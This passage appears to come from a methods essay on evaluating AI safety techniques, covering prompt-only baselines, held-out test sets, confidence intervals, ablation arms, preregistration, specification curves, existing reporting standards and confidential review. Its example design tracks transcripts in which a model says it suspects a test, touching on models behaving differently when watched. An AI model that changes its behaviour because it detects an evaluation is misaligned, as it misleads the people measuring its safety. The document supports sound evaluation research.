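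Researchers should tune prompts and settings on different requests from those they use for the final result. The International Network calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in its area. It suggests using two to five items for informal exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark of 500 harmful requests, that leaves about 125 for the final test. If the two arms then scored 12% and 8%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −3.4 to 11.4 points, too wide to show which arm's true rate is higher. The Network adds that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute numbers matter more. Researchers should therefore first work out how many requests the final test needs, and tune on the rest.

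Finally, the paper should report the uncertainty of the difference between arms as well as of each arm's score. With 500 requests per arm, rates of 12% and 8% have 95% confidence intervals of 9.2–14.8% and 5.6–10.4%. The interval for the difference is 0.3 to 7.7 points, which excludes zero even though the two arms' intervals overlap. Researchers can also use generalized linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrated these with data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

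When a safety method controls an agent, researchers should also repeat the two most important arms of their experiment with a few rewordings of the safety prompt. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models, running each task five times, reported that agents often handled real technical faults well but could fail when someone reworded an instruction.

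### An example, with the results left blank

Suppose the invented laboratory develops a method that fine-tunes a model on safe answers and adds a critic scaffold. The method uses three calls per request. The first drafts an answer, the second compares the draft with a list of safety rules, and the third writes the final version.

The prompt-only arm gets the critic's rules in its system prompt. The model uses three calls without a critic by writing two independent drafts and then choosing between them. The laboratory also runs the bare and prompt-only arms with a single call, because most developers would use the model that way.

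For the dummy, the laboratory trains the model on the same number of ordinary answers to harmless questions and replaces the critic's rules with a neutral request to reread the draft. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the dummy may be less safe than the untrained model. Comparing the method with the dummy would then make the method look better than it is, which is one reason to keep the prompt-only arm as the main comparison.

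Two more arms separate the training from the critic. One keeps everything except the critic, and the other keeps everything except the training.

| Arm | Safety prompt | Training | How it uses its calls | Settings tried | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Transcripts that mention a test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | No | None | 1 answer | | | | |
| Bare | No | None | 2 drafts, 1 choice | | | | |
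| Prompt-only | Yes | None | 1 answer | | | | |
| Prompt-only | Yes | None | 2 drafts, 1 choice | | | | |
| Method-only | No | Safety | Draft, critic, revision | | | | |
| Combined | Yes | Safety | Draft, critic, revision | | | | |
| Dummy | Yes | Harmless data | Draft, rereading, revision | | | | |
| Combined without critic | Yes | Safety | 2 drafts, 1 choice | | | | |
| Combined without training | Yes | None | Draft, critic, revision | | | | |

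The last column records whether the model says it suspects a test, because a page of safety rules could raise that suspicion. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks.

A second table gives the differences that support the paper's claims. All of its comparisons use three-call arms, except the last.

| Comparison | Effect it measures | Difference in harmful answers (points) | 95% interval |
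|---|---|---|---|
| Combined vs prompt-only | The method, for someone who has a good prompt | | |
| Method-only vs bare | The method, for someone who has no safety prompt | | |
| Combined vs dummy | The safety content of the training and the critic | | |
| Combined vs combined without critic | The critic | | |
| Combined vs combined without training | The training | | |
| Prompt-only, three calls vs one | Extra calls alone | | |

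Before running anything, the laboratory should name one row as its main result, most naturally the first, because one of the six comparisons could easily look significant by chance.

With 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the nine arms require 23,000 model calls and produce 9,000 answers to score. Training will probably cost more than testing, because the laboratory has to train the dummy and every version of the method it tries.

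### What existing standards ask for

Researchers already have plenty of checklists, and these seem to have some effect. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. In 2019 the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, which recommended sharing these materials but didn't require it, and the proportion rose above 75%. Other changes between the two years may explain part of the increase.

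Pineau's checklist covers the range of settings researchers considered and how they chose the best. The current NeurIPS checklist covers training and test details, including how researchers chose their settings, and access to code that reproduces the results. Neither has a separate item for prompts, so an author can answer every question truthfully and still compare a carefully prompted method with an unprompted baseline.

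REFORMS is a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers agreed on. It asks authors to identify the exact version of their code, describe how they tuned and selected models, and justify their baselines. Much like the tuning rule above, it warns that a baseline may be weak if researchers didn't select it with the same procedure as the new model. But Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for scientists who use machine learning as a tool, for example to predict how children's lives will turn out. Its scope excludes the typical NeurIPS paper that proposes a new method, although Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of the checklist could be useful there.

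OLMES, a standard for language-model benchmarks by Yuling Gu and colleagues, prescribes details such as how to format the prompt and which worked examples to include, instead of asking authors to disclose them. Following it avoids differences in answer format on the tests it covers, but it concerns comparisons between models and does not cover scaffolds or how to test a safety method.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from a 2025 paper by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, is mainly for people who build benchmarks for agents. One of its suggestions is to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, which serves as a dummy control for the benchmark itself.

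NIST released the first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on language-model evaluation, in January 2026 and accepted public comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft covers documentation of test settings, sensitivity to prompts, and transcript sharing. The International Network still cited the draft when it published its own guidance in July, and recommends it for advice on scaffold design. The draft focuses on measuring what a model can do.

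The International Network's document is the strictest about tuning. Under its guidance, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and should keep the prompt templates and code version with the results. However, it excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the tests that papers on safety methods mostly report.

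The "alignment profile" that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed in May 2026 is the only one of these designed for claims about alignment. Its six rows cover the level of the claim, evidence about the model, evidence from interactions with users, the scaffold, the setting where people will use the system, and the exact configurations the evidence supports. In the scaffold row, researchers describe the prompt template, memory and tools, and state whether they stayed fixed. Researchers may answer "not measured", which could let them avoid awkward questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that readers would see the contradiction between a broad claim and a column of "not measured".

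A description of a prompt is less useful than its exact text. Kapoor and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their written descriptions alone, which failed for 93.

| Standard | Exact prompts | Scaffold code | Tuning budget | Prompt-only arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pineau's checklist | No separate item | Recommends sharing code | Range of settings and how chosen | No |
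| Current NeurIPS checklist | No separate item | Asks for code in general | How settings were chosen | No |
| REFORMS (Kapoor and colleagues) | No | Asks for the exact code version | Tuning details | No, but authors must justify baselines |
| OLMES | Prescribes them | No | No | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | For the benchmark | For the benchmark | No | No |
| AI 800-2 draft (NIST) | As part of the test settings | Covers scaffold design | Covers optimisation of performance | No |
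| International Network | Yes | Test code, but not agents | Yes, every setting tried | No |
| Alignment profile (Vishwarupe and colleagues) | Description | Description | No | No |

The last column is empty because most of these standards are for measuring a model, and a prompt-only arm makes sense only when measuring a change to a model. A conference could address this by adding a question about how the model performs with written instructions alone and how many versions of those instructions the authors tried.

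### Preregistration and specification curves

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan names the arms, the benchmarks, the main comparison, the scorer and the rules for excluding unusable answers. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, and its version includes drafting the results report before testing begins. For the invented laboratory, the two blank tables would make up much of that draft.

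Gringras writes that preregistration is almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration would have made several misleading numbers in the field hard to produce. For example, Huang and Caragea computed the debate score in their product-attribute study from the best round for each group of products. With a preregistered plan, they would have had to set the number of rounds in advance. Tu and Tu would have had to decide in advance whether to report the best of three training runs or their average.

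Naming the scorer in advance also matters. In Gringras's study, using keyword search instead of a judge model to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings. Researchers can change a preregistered plan as long as readers can see what changed and when. The questions Gringras had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out not to test a safety property, so Gringras added a proper set of sycophancy questions in a dated addendum and kept the original ones as a non-safety comparison.

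Preregistration doesn't make a comparison fair. Researchers can register a weak baseline and then test against it, and preregistration would not have revealed the software bug that damaged the baselines in mathematical reasoning. Preregistration helps more if someone who doubts the method reads the plan before the experiment starts, when adding an arm is still easy.

Researchers can use a specification curve when choices have no single right answer. They list the reasonable options for each choice, repeat the analysis with many combinations, and plot the effects from smallest to largest. If the method helps in nearly all the combinations, its success doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

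The scores that Shao and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are enough for a tiny example. Training with correct rewards brought the model to 78.5% on MATH-500, and they tested the untrained model with five different prompts. Depending on which of those prompts serves as the baseline, the gain is 9.7, 15.3, 16.9, 22.7 or 29.1 points. The training looks useful every time, but the headline gain was the largest of the five. (A proper curve would also vary the prompt for the trained model.)

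A complete curve is rarely possible. Gringras listed 29 choices that a researcher could make differently, and even two options for each would give more than 500 million combinations. Gringras therefore planned a main curve of 18 analyses, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and an exploratory curve of 384 analyses.

Specification curves can also make a result look more robust than it is. If all 384 analyses use answers from a scaffold that dropped the multiple-choice options, all 384 will share the error. Researchers can pad a curve with near-identical analyses that agree. The curves are best at catching results that depend on scoring or data exclusions, while a missing experimental arm requires a new experiment.

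### Objections to stricter standards

The protocol treats the method as a unit and adds one arm for each component removed, so a five-part method needs 12 arms. Testing every combination of the five components and a safety prompt would take 64, before anyone changes the model or the benchmark. If two components both appear useless, they may be doing the same job, so researchers should add an arm without either.

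Another objection is that only the whole system matters, because that is what developers use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a good argument for testing whole systems. They imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Testing the model alone would not reveal how differently the two services behave.

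Developers often rewrite prompts and replace models, and each change creates a system that nobody has tested. Testing only the complete bundle doesn't show them which changes are risky. If separate arms show that the critic produced most of the gain, developers can rewrite the training data with some confidence and will know to be careful about removing the critic. A company that will ship exactly the system it tested can skip the extra arms, provided it claims only that the system is safer. It should still run the prompt-only arm, because it may not need the method.

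Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that research benchmarks are still needed even though companies have operating data, such as clicks, response times and how many users return. They say such data measure whether a system serves the company's goals, and may not show whether users can check what it tells them.

A laboratory can run a prompt-only arm and publish the score without revealing the prompt, so secrecy doesn't justify omitting the experiment. Withholding the prompt itself is sometimes reasonable, since a critic's list of forbidden details could help an attacker. But it isn't always necessary, as Anthropic already publishes the system prompts for its own apps.

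The most serious objection to requiring strong baselines is that it discourages new ideas. A new method will often lose a fair comparison at first because it has had months of work, while its older rival may have had years. Sparse autoencoders, for example, steered models poorly in AxBench but did much better once researchers found better ways to label and choose features. If reviewers reject every method that fails to beat a well-written prompt, some promising ones will be abandoned.

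The problem is the reviewers' rule that a method must beat its baseline, and weakening the baseline is a bad way to fix it. A paper could report that a method loses to a prompt by five points, explain why the method might improve, and deserve publication for the idea. Some journals offer registered reports, which means they accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Conferences could do the same for safety methods. Authors would then have less to gain from a poor baseline, because acceptance would no longer depend on beating it.

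### A cheaper version for small groups

The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. For a small group testing a safety method, three arms would be a good start: the bare model with one call, the prompt-only arm with as many calls as the method, and the combined arm. For the invented laboratory's method, these arms require 7,000 calls instead of 23,000, and the laboratory would not need to train a dummy.

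A group that can't run every arm should keep the full 500 requests per arm and run fewer arms. Nine arms with 160 requests each would use about as many calls as three arms with 500, but every comparison would be too imprecise to interpret. The group should also do everything that takes almost no extra work, such as publishing the prompts, the number of settings tried and all the model's answers.

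The three arms can show that a method improves on a good prompt for one model and one set of requests. The paper should not make claims about which part of the method is responsible or whether its supposed active ingredient matters, because testing those claims requires more arms. A better-funded group can add them later if the first result looks promising.

### Confidential review for laboratories

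A promise to share materials on request is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 open-access journal papers whose authors had promised to share their data if asked, but the data never arrived for 93% of the papers.

A laboratory that can't publish its prompts could show them to an outside reviewer, such as a government institute or an independent testing organisation, along with the scaffold code, the logs and the list of settings tried. The reviewer's main job would be to confirm that the prompt-only arm contained the critic's rules and to re-run a few arms chosen at random. The laboratory would then publish the completed tables with the reviewer's account of what was and wasn't checked.

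The Transparency and Openness Promotion standards for scientific journals are a precedent, and they have three levels. At the lowest, authors say whether their materials are available. At the next, they deposit the materials in a trusted repository. At the highest, the journal confirms before publication that the materials produce the reported results.

That last step can take a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. It is more realistic for a reviewer to re-run a few randomly chosen arms than to check everything, and a laboratory that doesn't know which arms will be chosen has a reason to get all of them right.

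Two additions would make the arrangement more trustworthy. Before testing, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic hash of each prompt, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. If the prompt later became public, anyone could confirm that it was the one tested. The laboratory could also release a substitute prompt without the sensitive details and report the score with that prompt as well.

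A reviewer still depends on what the laboratory provides, and one who hopes for repeat business may be lenient. But large developers may have to produce similar evidence under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the experiment supports the causal claim made from it), external validity and reproducibility. A company that credits its safety training with a gain would have trouble demonstrating internal validity without a prompt-only arm.
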